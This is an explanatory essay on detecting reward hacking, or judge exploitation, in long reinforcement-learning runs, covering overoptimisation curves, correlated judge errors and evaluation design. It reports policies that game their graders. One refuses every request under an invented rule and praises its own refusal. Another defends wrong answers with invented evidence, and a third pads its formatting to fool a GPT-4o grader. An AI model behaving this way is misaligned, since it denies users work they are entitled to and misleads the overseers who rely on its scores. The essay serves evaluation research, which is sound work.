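# Telling real improvement from judge exploitation in longer reinforcement-learning runs

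## Learned judges and the point at which more training stops helping

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scorer can be an answer key for maths problems, but essays and advice have no key, so developers use a learned judge. This is either a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer) or another language model that grades the answers. Learned judges make mistakes, so the score can rise over a long training run because the answers are improving or because the model is producing more answers that the judge overrates, and the rise looks the same in both cases.

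Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained three small chat models on open-ended instructions for up to 1,200 steps, with a judge awarding each answer between 0 and 9 points. Given enough steps, most of the models reached the full 9. An evaluator who had only those scores would see hundreds of steps of steady progress and then a perfect mark. The team also had a much larger judge, which supplied no reward during the runs, grade the models at different points in training. Its scores rose, peaked and then fell badly, and they fell again when the team gave the training judge a list of criteria to grade from. The answers apparently improved for a while, and the evaluator has to determine for how long.

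### How a judge's score becomes training

Researchers call the model under training the policy. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common algorithm for training it, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers; Liu and colleagues used eight. The training judge, which supplies the reward, scores each answer. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then changes the policy's weights slightly to make the tokens (words or parts of words) in above-average answers more probable and those in below-average answers less probable. It also limits how much a single update can reinforce any token.

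Suppose four answers get 5, 6, 6 and 9 points. The average is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the answers enter the update with weights of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The last answer has the most influence, whatever the reason for its 9. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a run that collapsed after the reward model had learned to score apologies highly and the policy produced more and more of them.

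Developers accept this risk partly because AI labels are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. That bias is a problem in long runs because random errors tend to cancel over thousands of updates, whereas a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, pushes the policy the same way every time.

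A rubric, one attempt to make the judge's task more concrete, is a list of criteria, often weighted, that the judge checks one by one. Lambert reproduces one for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. It has hard rules, such as exactly five artefacts and a different culture and period for each, and softer principles, such as language that stimulates curiosity. A program could nearly check the number of artefacts, but whether the language stimulates curiosity still depends on the judge's taste.

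To see what extra training did, an evaluator compares checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policy at given steps. Steps make a poor ruler across different runs, though, because two runs with different settings can move very different distances in the same number of steps. Researchers therefore also measure how far the policy's outputs have moved from where they began, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance:

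KL = average of [log π(y) − log π₀(y)], over answers y that the current policy writes

Here π(y) is the probability that the current policy gives to answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it. With natural logarithms, the KL distance is measured in nats. A distance of 20 nats over a 400-token answer averages 0.05 nats per token, so the current policy gives a typical token in its own answer a probability about 5% higher than the starting model did. These small differences multiply into a very large one over the whole answer. Many training recipes subtract a multiple of the KL distance from the reward to keep the policy close to the starting model.

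### The curve that Gao and colleagues measured

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurement of what happens as KL distance grows. Tracking true quality at many points along many runs would have taken too many human comparisons to be practical, so Gao et al. replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and defined its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both its score and the gold model's score.

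They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling the policy itself stays fixed: it writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning the weights change. Both ways, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, and setting the gold score R to zero at the start, they fitted:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − β·d)
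- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β, which differ between the two methods, describe roughly how fast quality rises at first and how fast the gain erodes. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trying several, not by deriving them. They chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit the data when they extended the range to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning form cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

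The peak of the second curve is easy to find. Its derivative is α − β·log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. So

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

and putting that back into the formula leaves R(d*) = β·d*.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8, where d* = exp(1.5), or about 4.5 (a KL distance of about 20 nats). It returns to zero when log d = α/β = 2.5, at a KL distance of about 148 nats. The policy is then no better than before training, though the proxy score may well be at its highest.

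The top of this curve is broad. The gold score is already 1.71 at 10 nats and still 1.66 at 40, so quadrupling the KL distance leaves it almost unchanged. An evaluator with noisy benchmarks would probably call that stretch a plateau. The decline that follows is faster in training steps than the KL figures suggest, because in these experiments KL distance grew roughly with the square of the step count when there was no KL penalty, which makes d roughly proportional to steps. The formula returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times d*, so a run that peaked at step 400 would be back at its starting quality by about step 1,090.

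Larger proxy models lowered β and left α nearly unchanged, which moves the peak later and higher. More preference data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. At any KL distance, the gold score was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping early.

The smooth curve is also an average over many prompts, and the scores for a single prompt can be too erratic to show where the peak is. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", from 10 samples the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher but the gold model scored at −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

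### What later work changed

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Their performance can also rise and then fall as optimisation continues, even though they have no separate judge to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in three such methods on a summarisation task, using models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the grader. Runs with a loose KL constraint often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 2022 formula fitted the win rates well, but a plain quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for the logarithm is weaker than the evidence for the general shape.

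How far a policy can safely be optimized against a learned judge should depend on how much data the judge was trained on. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models the achievable gain in true quality as growing roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL distance the policy is allowed to move. Once K passes log M, moving further brings no more gain and risks a decline. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the useful K and raises the gain by about 40%.

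They tested the half of the law that concerns data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The fit was very good, though for the smallest proxy a plain log M did almost as well. The larger limitation is that they tested only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of answers already sampled, and did not train a policy. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain, so a developer running GRPO cannot use this law to decide when to stop training.

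A faulty judge does not always make true quality rise and then fall during training. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a judge that overrates every answer by the same constant still ranks them perfectly, so selecting by its score does no harm. The harm depends on where the errors occur and how large they are. In the analysis in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a judge that is inaccurate among its top-scoring answers looks acceptable while the policy stays close to its start, but the win rate collapses as KL distance grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if a judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but more likely than under an exponential distribution, some policies can earn unlimited reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the model they started from.

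### Over-optimisation and judge exploitation

Writers often use "over-optimisation" and "reward hacking" interchangeably, but an evaluator needs two separate ideas. Over-optimisation is the phase of a run in which the training judge's score (the proxy score) still rises while true quality falls. Judge exploitation is a way for the policy to raise its proxy score through the judge's errors, whether or not true quality falls.

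Exploitation can go on indefinitely without any over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the proxy score is true quality X plus independent random noise Z, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for luck, and the share of each extra point that reflects real quality is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If true quality and the judge's error have equal variances, half of each point gained in the judge's score is real improvement and half is error, so quality never falls. Gao and colleagues did observe a fall, which they explain mainly by training moving the policy's answers outside the range the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

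A score can also rise through exploitation alone while quality stays flat. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case from automated prompt rewriting in which one change raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score measured how well the model's rationales matched the expected ones. The new rationales mimicked the expected wording, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

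An evaluator who waits for quality to drop will find exploitation late or never. A plateau in quality doesn't prove exploitation, though. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a policy can stall near a bad answer that the judge gives a middling score, if that score is still above the policy's current average. The proxy score should flatten too in such a stall, which is one reason to plot it alongside the other metrics.

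Testing on held-out prompts can reveal ordinary overfitting, because a model that has memorised its training prompts does worse on new ones. That test does not help here, where the policy exploits the judge's errors. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained got their 9s on held-out prompts, because the judge made the same errors there.

Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had defined true quality in advance. Outside such an experiment, nobody observes true quality. Human graders are expensive, and they sometimes prefer answers that only appear to do what was asked. An outside judge, one that supplies no reward in the run, is the obvious substitute, but it makes errors too. When Liu and colleagues switched to judges that reason before scoring to supply the training reward, the large outside judge's scores rose along with the proxy score, but the answers that earned them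 were worthless to the user. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might no longer hold once policies could manipulate a judge.

The evaluator therefore has to infer quality from several imperfect measures and how each changes as training lengthens. Real improvement should show up on measures whose errors are unrelated, whereas exploitation should raise the measures that share the training judge's errors and leave the others flat or falling. The inference is weaker when the measures' errors are correlated, and Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models have a good deal in common.

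## Choosing benchmarks that do not share the judge's errors

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a method for scoring the answers. Evaluators usually run several, and rising scores on all of them can look convincing even when the graders share an error. For example, if ten benchmarks all use graders that overrate long, confident answers, a policy that has learned to write such answers will gain on all ten. The breadth of a set of benchmarks therefore depends on how many independent sources of error it contains, which can be far fewer than the number of benchmarks.

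Independence matters more than accuracy here, because the evaluator is comparing checkpoints. Suppose that a benchmark's score is the true quality of the answers plus some error. Between an early and a late checkpoint,

change in score = change in quality + change in error

so an error that stays the same throughout the run cancels out. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports scores from two judges, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b, for models trained to make fewer factual mistakes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, gpt-oss-120b marked more leniently, but both judges recorded large drops for the same two training methods. The errors to worry about are the ones that grow during training. They grow on a benchmark when the habits that the training judge overrates also earn marks from the benchmark's grader.

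### What a panel of judges is worth

An evaluator might hope to get independent errors by using several judges from different developers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this helps. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), then k judges carry as much information as

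n = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

independent ones. The measured φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. However many similar judges joined the panel, its worth could not exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

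Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a company and 0.39 across companies, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from two companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. The problem may get worse as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It also found that judges favour models similar to themselves.

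Kohli tested classification and a choice between two answers, so the correlation could differ for long, open-ended answers. Nobody had optimised the test items against a judge, either. A long training run is a harsher test because it steers the policy towards one judge's errors, and the evaluator needs to know whether other graders share those errors.

### A ladder of evidence

The available kinds of evidence form a rough ladder, starting with the grader closest to the training reward.

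| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge, held-out prompts | Memorised training prompts | Exploitation of that judge |
| Outside judge, same prompts | Errors peculiar to the training judge | Errors that both judges make |
| Judge-graded benchmark, other prompts | Gains limited to the training prompts or format | Errors common to language-model judges |
| Answer-checked benchmark near the trained task | Whether answers became more correct | Qualities that no key covers, such as style |
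| Answer-checked benchmark far from the trained task | Damage to other abilities, or broad gains | Whether the trained skill improved |
| Human assessment | Answers that are useless to a reader | Mistakes that a hurried reader overlooks |

In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) evaluated their policy mainly with the training judge, on held-out prompts. They generated about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, received only the question, while the training judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also received the rubric and the source passage. On held-out questions, the policy's score from the judge rose from 26.1% to 71.7% after reinforcement learning. Supervised training on example answers had reached 41.8%.

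That is good evidence against memorisation but not against judge exploitation, and the same is true of the 9s that Liu and colleagues' policies earned on held-out prompts. These rubrics listed expected keywords, for instance, so a policy could score higher on new questions by filling its answers with likely technical terms. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that held-out reward cannot rule out exploitation of this judge, and that they had not yet measured the judge's reliability against other judges or people. They also used the held-out score to choose which checkpoint to report, so if the policy was exploiting the judge, they would tend to choose a checkpoint where the exploitation succeeded.

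### When the outside judge makes the same mistake

An outside judge should catch errors that only the training judge makes. Liu and colleagues show that this can work well but can also fail completely. Their outside judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose verdicts they defined as the gold standard. They used examples it had labelled to train smaller judges, Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B), and gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts.

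The outside judge's scores rose and then fell in the runs where a small judge gave a score without reasoning first. By the end of these runs, every policy was exploiting its judge. Larger judges delayed the exploitation and allowed a higher peak in true quality, but neither the 14-billion-parameter judge nor a KL penalty at any of the four strengths tested prevented the exploitation. The outside judge worked as intended in all these runs.

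With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the outside judge's scores instead rose along with the proxy score, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then quickly. An evaluator who saw only those two curves would have reported a success. But in all 100 of the Llama policy's answers that the team inspected, the policy refused the request, cited an invented rule against it and added a note praising the refusal. The judge's instructions already told it to mark down answers written to manipulate the score, and several attempts to rewrite the instructions to catch this trick failed.

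The two judges probably shared the error because Liu and colleagues had trained the reasoning judges to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. When they trained reasoning judges without access to that reasoning, the policies exploited those judges in the ordinary way and the outside judge's scores fell. Imitation may instead have made the small judges harder to exploit, so that only a trick strong enough to fool gpt-oss-120b could still earn full marks. Either way, the usual test of a judge did not predict this difference. On ordinary answers, the 4-billion-parameter judge that had imitated the reasoning scored 85.9 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 100 is perfect, and the one that had not scored 85.1.

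### Why a second judge-graded benchmark adds little

If the problem was that two judges came from the same model family, a well-known benchmark with a different judge and different prompts should expose it. Arena-Hard-V2 has 500 difficult user queries, such as software and maths problems, and 250 creative writing prompts. Here the judge is GPT-4.1, which compares each answer with one from a baseline model. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) found that Arena-Hard's ranking of 23 models had a correlation of about 0.9 with a ranking based on human votes, which gives developers some reason to trust such benchmarks. However, that correlation was measured across finished models from many developers, and it may not hold within a single run that is optimising against a judge.

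It did not hold in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The Llama policy that had learned to refuse and praise itself scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, just above DeepSeek-R1 and just below OpenAI's o3, even though Arena-Hard used a different judge and different prompts from training and compared responses instead of scoring them out of 9.

I doubt that an evaluator could rely on harder questions to expose this kind of policy. The same policy scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, but even that was probably far too high, because a 70-billion-parameter model built on the same Llama generation scored 8.2%. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, also learned to write text aimed at the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level with o3's 86.8%. These figures include Arena-Hard's correction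 for length and formatting. Without it, this policy won more than 97% of comparisons on both sets.

The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not reach such scores, so a long run against a reasoning judge does not always end this way. Still, an evaluator who checked the Llama policies with gpt-oss-120b and then with Arena-Hard would have been reassured by both results, even though the policies were useless.

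A rise on a second judge-graded benchmark may add little evidence of real improvement, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Suppose an evaluator initially considers real improvement and pure exploitation of the judge equally likely. If the policy has really improved, any given benchmark rises 90% of the time. If it is only exploiting the judge, a judge-graded benchmark rises 50% of the time. A rise on one judge-graded benchmark therefore moves the odds in favour of real improvement from 1:1 to 0.9/0.5, or 1.8:1. If, under exploitation, a second judge-graded benchmark rises 90% of the time when the first one has, its rise multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 and leaves them at 1.8:1. If the second benchmark is instead answer-checked and would rise only 10% of the time under exploitation, its rise multiplies the odds by nine, to about 16:1.

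Other experiments are consistent with this. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), training on preferences produced very small gains on every measure except the language-model judge's score. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues trained policies against deliberately biased judges, and most Arena-Hard scores barely fell.

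### An answer key in a judge's hands

Some benchmarks have an answer key but still use a judge to decide whether an answer matches it. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is one example, and evaluators can easily mistake it for a benchmark that doesn't use a judge.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes how this went wrong by accident. Su's team trained four models with four mixtures of rewards, 16 runs in all. In one run, Qwen3-4B answered HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, and its only reward came from GPT-4o, which compared its answers with the correct ones. GPT-4o also graded the model on SimpleQA, which was not part of the training. Judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more.

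The team then used a simple rule to check whether each response contained the reference answer or its significant words. On a sample of 150 questions from the end of training, GPT-4o marked 47 responses (31.3%) correct, but about 40 of those did not contain the reference answer. Across all 150 responses, 6.7% contained it, compared with 8.0% for the model before training, so training had not made the policy's answers more accurate.

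The exploiting policy had started adding headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled as key context to its responses. To test whether this explained its scores, Su had GPT-4o add similar formatting to the untrained model's responses without changing their content. The judged accuracy of those responses rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. This suggests that formatting affected the scores, but GPT-4o may also have added some correct facts. Reformatting also raised the exploiting policy's SimpleQA score by 10 points, which is odd if the judge already scored its formatting highest. Its HotpotQA score did fall, by 4 points.

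Grading the responses again would not have exposed the problem, because repeated grading measures random error and this error was consistent. Over five repeats, GPT-4o's average was 33.1% with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The matching rule was crude (it can miss a paraphrase, for example), but it was enough to settle the question because formatting could not raise its scores.

None of the other 15 runs showed the jump, including those in which other models trained with the same reward. Su's team later switched to a much shorter judge prompt and has not seen the problem since. However, they use the new judge for both training and evaluation, so they might miss a slow drift, though a sudden jump to 95% would still stand out on the judge's score curve.

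### Fixed rules, near the task and far from it

A program that compares an answer with a key can make mistakes, but they rarely resemble those of a language model reading an essay. Such a program is most useful when it checks a task as close as possible to the trained one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates this with GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The training judge, a small language model, was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. A fixed rule also checked whether the final answer was right.

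Without any regularisation, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% correct to 1.9%. The same policy reached 72.9% when the rule supplied the reward, so neither the model nor the task caused the drop. The decline was less obvious in a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. Its judge score rose sharply while its true accuracy peaked early and then fell to about 21%, still well above the 3% it started from. An evaluator who compared only the first and last checkpoints would have seen a real gain and missed the decline. With the rule as reward, that policy reached 52%.

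Essays and advice have no final answer to check, but a program can check some of their features, such as word count, whether a list has five items, or whether a quotation appears in the source. These checks barely measure writing quality, but they would probably have caught the Llama policy that refused to write essays, since a refusal rarely meets a minimum word count. Liu and colleagues reported no answer-checked benchmark.

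A fixed rule is an independent check only if it is not part of the reward. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) rewarded a policy for writing programs that passed the two simplest unit tests for each problem. Its programs became barely more correct on the full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem. An evaluator who had reused the two training tests would have measured the proxy score again.

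Answer-checked benchmarks far from the trained task can show that training has damaged other abilities or improved something general. A flat result on them is hard to interpret, because a policy can become much better at giving advice without getting any better at algebra. So a suite made up almost entirely of distant benchmarks also needs one closer to the task. The suite in *How2Everything* (2026) is an example, with 12 benchmarks of which only AlpacaEval is judge-graded.

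Bhattarai and colleagues ran four distant benchmarks, and their policy improved on all of them. Its score rose from 84.5% to 85.4% on GSM8K and from 50.1% to 52.9% on the harder MATH problems. The largest gains were on two versions of GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, where it rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on Main and from 24.2% to 32.3% on Diamond. These results are better evidence of real improvement than the jump to 71.7% on the judge's own scale.

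The four gains are weaker evidence than four separate successes would be, because GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA Main and the other two benchmarks both test maths, so they cover closer to two areas than four. GPQA questions have four options, and the untrained model scored no better than guessing. The gain on GPQA may come partly from new scientific competence and partly from giving answers in a form that the scoring program can read. The results come from a single run with no error bars, so the gain of 0.9 points on GSM8K could easily be chance.

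### What human readers add

Human readers sometimes confirm what the judges found. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four language-model judges preferred the trained policy to its starting model in 57% to 62% of comparisons. A majority of human readers preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the starting model in 8.7%. The humans called more ties, but when they chose, they favoured the trained policy about as strongly as the judges did. The test was small and the readers were not experts, but Liu and colleagues' Llama policy would have failed this kind of check.

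People can also miss subtler exploitation, particularly when the training judge learned from human preferences. Wen and colleagues tested this with questions about long passages. After they trained a policy against each of two reward models, human evaluators approved its answers 6 and 9 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more correct. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The policy had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The evaluators could not check much because they had only three minutes per question and a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The reference answers came from people with no time limit.

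Human ratings are also noisy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale. Adding more readers can average out that noise, but not a shared tendency to believe a confident argument. To resist that tendency, readers need more time, the source material, or expertise in the subject.

### A minimum suite

For a run on open-ended tasks, I would want at least the following:

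- The training judge on held-out prompts. This gives the proxy score, and the evaluator needs it to see whether the other measures are keeping up.
- An outside judge on the same answers. It should not have labelled the training judge's data, taught it to reason or shared its grading prompt. Grading the same answers matters because any disagreement then comes from the judges and not from a change of prompts.
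- One judge-graded benchmark with other prompts, such as Arena-Hard. It can show that a gain is confined to the training prompts. If it rises while everything below it on this list stays flat, that is a reason for suspicion.
- One answer-checked benchmark as near to the trained skill as possible, with a program applying the key. Where only a judge can apply the key, a crude text match on the same answers is a cheap safeguard.
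- Two answer-checked benchmarks far from the trained task and from each other, for example one in maths and one in science, to detect damage or broad gains. The starting model should score well above chance and well below the maximum on both, or there is little room to see a change.
- People reading a few dozen answers from several checkpoints, without knowing which checkpoint wrote which answer. They should have enough time to check the facts, and they should read answers with the highest proxy scores as well as a random sample, since a trick that works on the judge will be most common among those.

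## Comparing shorter and longer training fairly

The difference in benchmark scores between an early and a late checkpoint can come from factors other than the extra training, such as the learning-rate schedule, random variation between runs, the settings for generating answers, or how the evaluator picked the late checkpoint. Most of these are easy to control before the run starts and hard to correct afterwards.

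### One run or several

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the policy's weights. Many recipes lower it along a cosine curve that reaches its minimum at the planned last step, which makes checkpoints within a run hard to compare. At step 500, the learning rate is still about half its peak in a run planned for 1,000 steps, but it has already reached its minimum in a run planned for 500. The final decay usually improves a model somewhat, so part of the gain between steps 500 and 1,000 of the longer run would come from the schedule rather than the extra training.

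The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a solution for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. The developers kept the main run at a constant learning rate. Whenever they wanted a finished model, they copied the current checkpoint and lowered the copy's learning rate to zero. Finished models of different training lengths therefore came from the same main run and all ended with the learning rate lowered to zero.

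Reinforcement-learning runs often avoid the problem because their learning rate stays constant after a short warm-up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this, partly because developers rarely know in advance how long such a run will last. With a constant rate, an evaluator can compare checkpoints of the same run directly. If the rate decays, a fair comparison needs decayed copies like those above, or separate runs that each complete their own schedule.

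Comparing separate short and long runs takes more compute and adds noise, because the runs use prompts in a different order and sample different answers. Two checkpoints of one run share the same training up to the earlier one. A single run may have been lucky throughout, though, so the best design is several runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes their random choices. The evaluator saves checkpoints at the same steps in every run, calculates the change within each run and averages the changes.

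### What counts as longer

Training steps are a natural measure of length within one run, but they are a poor way to compare recipes that generate different numbers of answers per step. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, generated 768 answers per step, while Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, generated 64, so the same number of steps produced 12 times as many answers in the first study. Counting answers or computing time makes such runs easier to compare. Khatri and colleagues used GPU-hours and found that some methods that led with small amounts of compute fell behind with large amounts, so a ranking at one length may not hold at another.

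KL distance is useful for comparing runs with different judges, since one judge may push the policy faster than the other. In Wang's first eight runs, policies learned to fool the weaker of two judges 3 to 4.5 times sooner than the stronger one when measured in steps, but only about 2.5 times sooner when measured in KL distance, because policies also moved faster under the weaker judge.

Proxy scores at equal KL distance are not comparable between runs with different KL penalties. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL distance but left true quality unchanged. Steps are usually enough for comparing checkpoints of one run, and KL distance is a helpful second axis across runs. The evaluator should choose the main axis before seeing the results, because the choice can change the conclusion. In Wang's first stage, the judge alone determined the pace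 of exploitation when it was measured in steps, but both the judge and the policy did when it was measured in KL distance.

### Checkpoints and seeds

Exploitation can start very early. Wang scored the policies every 5 steps up to step 50 and every 10 steps after that. In nine of the 12 policy-judge pairings, the policy began to exploit the judge, by a stated threshold, between steps 13 and 23. Khatri and colleagues scored theirs every 100 steps, with 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out prompts. That interval suits a smooth curve over 7,400 steps, but it would have missed the start of exploitation in all of Wang's pairings. It therefore makes sense to save checkpoints often at first and less often later.

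A single checkpoint can also be unrepresentative. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a study of pretraining, one method led by 2.93 points at step 10,000. Averaged over six checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 10,000, it trailed by 0.28 points, and it led at only two of the six. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that averaging over neighbouring checkpoints made comparisons between models more reliable. When quality is changing quickly during a run, the average has to cover a short stretch, or it will blur the change the evaluator wants to see.

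Averaging checkpoints cannot remove differences between runs. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book of lessons from reinforcement-learning experiments, uses a standard formula for the number of runs needed in each of two groups:

n = 15.7 · σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the true difference between the groups and σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in seed. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Verma's σ was about 5 points, so detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 16 runs per group, 3 points about 44, and 2 points nearly 100.

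Few developers can afford that, but σ varies a great deal between setups, so an evaluator has to measure it on the setup in question. *QLPO* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.5 and 0.7 points across three GRPO seeds, for accuracy averaged over five benchmarks. At 0.7 points, the formula gives about two runs per group to detect a 2-point difference, though it underestimates the number needed when there are so few runs. By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a range of 7.7 points across three seeds of one supervised fine-tuning recipe, which was more than any change to the data or recipe achieved.

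For early and late checkpoints from the same runs, the formula becomes n = 7.8 · s² / Δ², where s is the standard deviation of the change across runs. In one of Wang's pairings, the accuracy of four seeds changed by +6.5, +1.0, −1.5 and +4.5 points over 150 steps. That gives an s of about 3.6 points, so detecting a 5-point change would take about four runs and a 2-point change about 25. A single seed could have shown a gain of 6.5 points or a loss of 1.5.

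Scoring the same checkpoint repeatedly makes its score more precise, but it can't replace more training runs, because another run might have turned out differently.

### Keeping the test the same

Changing how the policy generates its answers can reverse a result. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on maths with a cap of about 4,000 tokens per answer and gave no reward to answers that hit the cap before finishing. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, the trained model beat its starting model by 34.8 points when both had a 4,000-token limit, but trailed it by 30.2 points when both had a 64,000-token limit.

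Training taught the model to reason briefly, and it largely lost the ability to benefit from a higher token limit. At the higher limit, its answers averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with about 27,000 for the starting model. An evaluator who tested only at the training cap would have seen a large gain and missed this loss, so testing at a much higher limit is also worthwhile.

Temperature, which controls how random the answers are, also needs to stay fixed. At temperature 1, the policy samples each token according to its own probabilities, and under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that changing the temperature alone could shift a model's accuracy on maths benchmarks by up to 15%, and changing the hardware could shift it by up to 8%. Verma reports that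 a 14-billion-parameter model gained 16.7 points under greedy decoding but lost 23.6 points with its thinking mode on.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using the best temperature for each model. This is reasonable for ranking finished models from different developers, but when comparing checkpoints of one run, it would give the evaluator another setting to tune in favour of a preferred result.

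The program that reads the final answer can mismeasure accuracy even if nobody changes it. Wang's policies had learned to put the final number after four hash signs, and some drifted away from that format during training. In two of the four seeds above, measured accuracy at step 150 was 1% and 6% under a strict program that required the hash signs. It did not fall under a lenient program that took the last number in the answer when the hash signs were missing. The lenient program also made mistakes. Of 300 checked answers that it had marked wrong and the judge had accepted, 17 were correct.

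### Why the best checkpoint overstates a gain

Developers often report the score of a run's best checkpoint. That score is likely to be too high, because a checkpoint can score highest partly through luck. If training has no effect on a benchmark score, and each checkpoint's score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3.4 points (roughly what 200 questions give), the best of 5 checkpoints will score about 4 points too high on average, and the best of 20 about 6.3.

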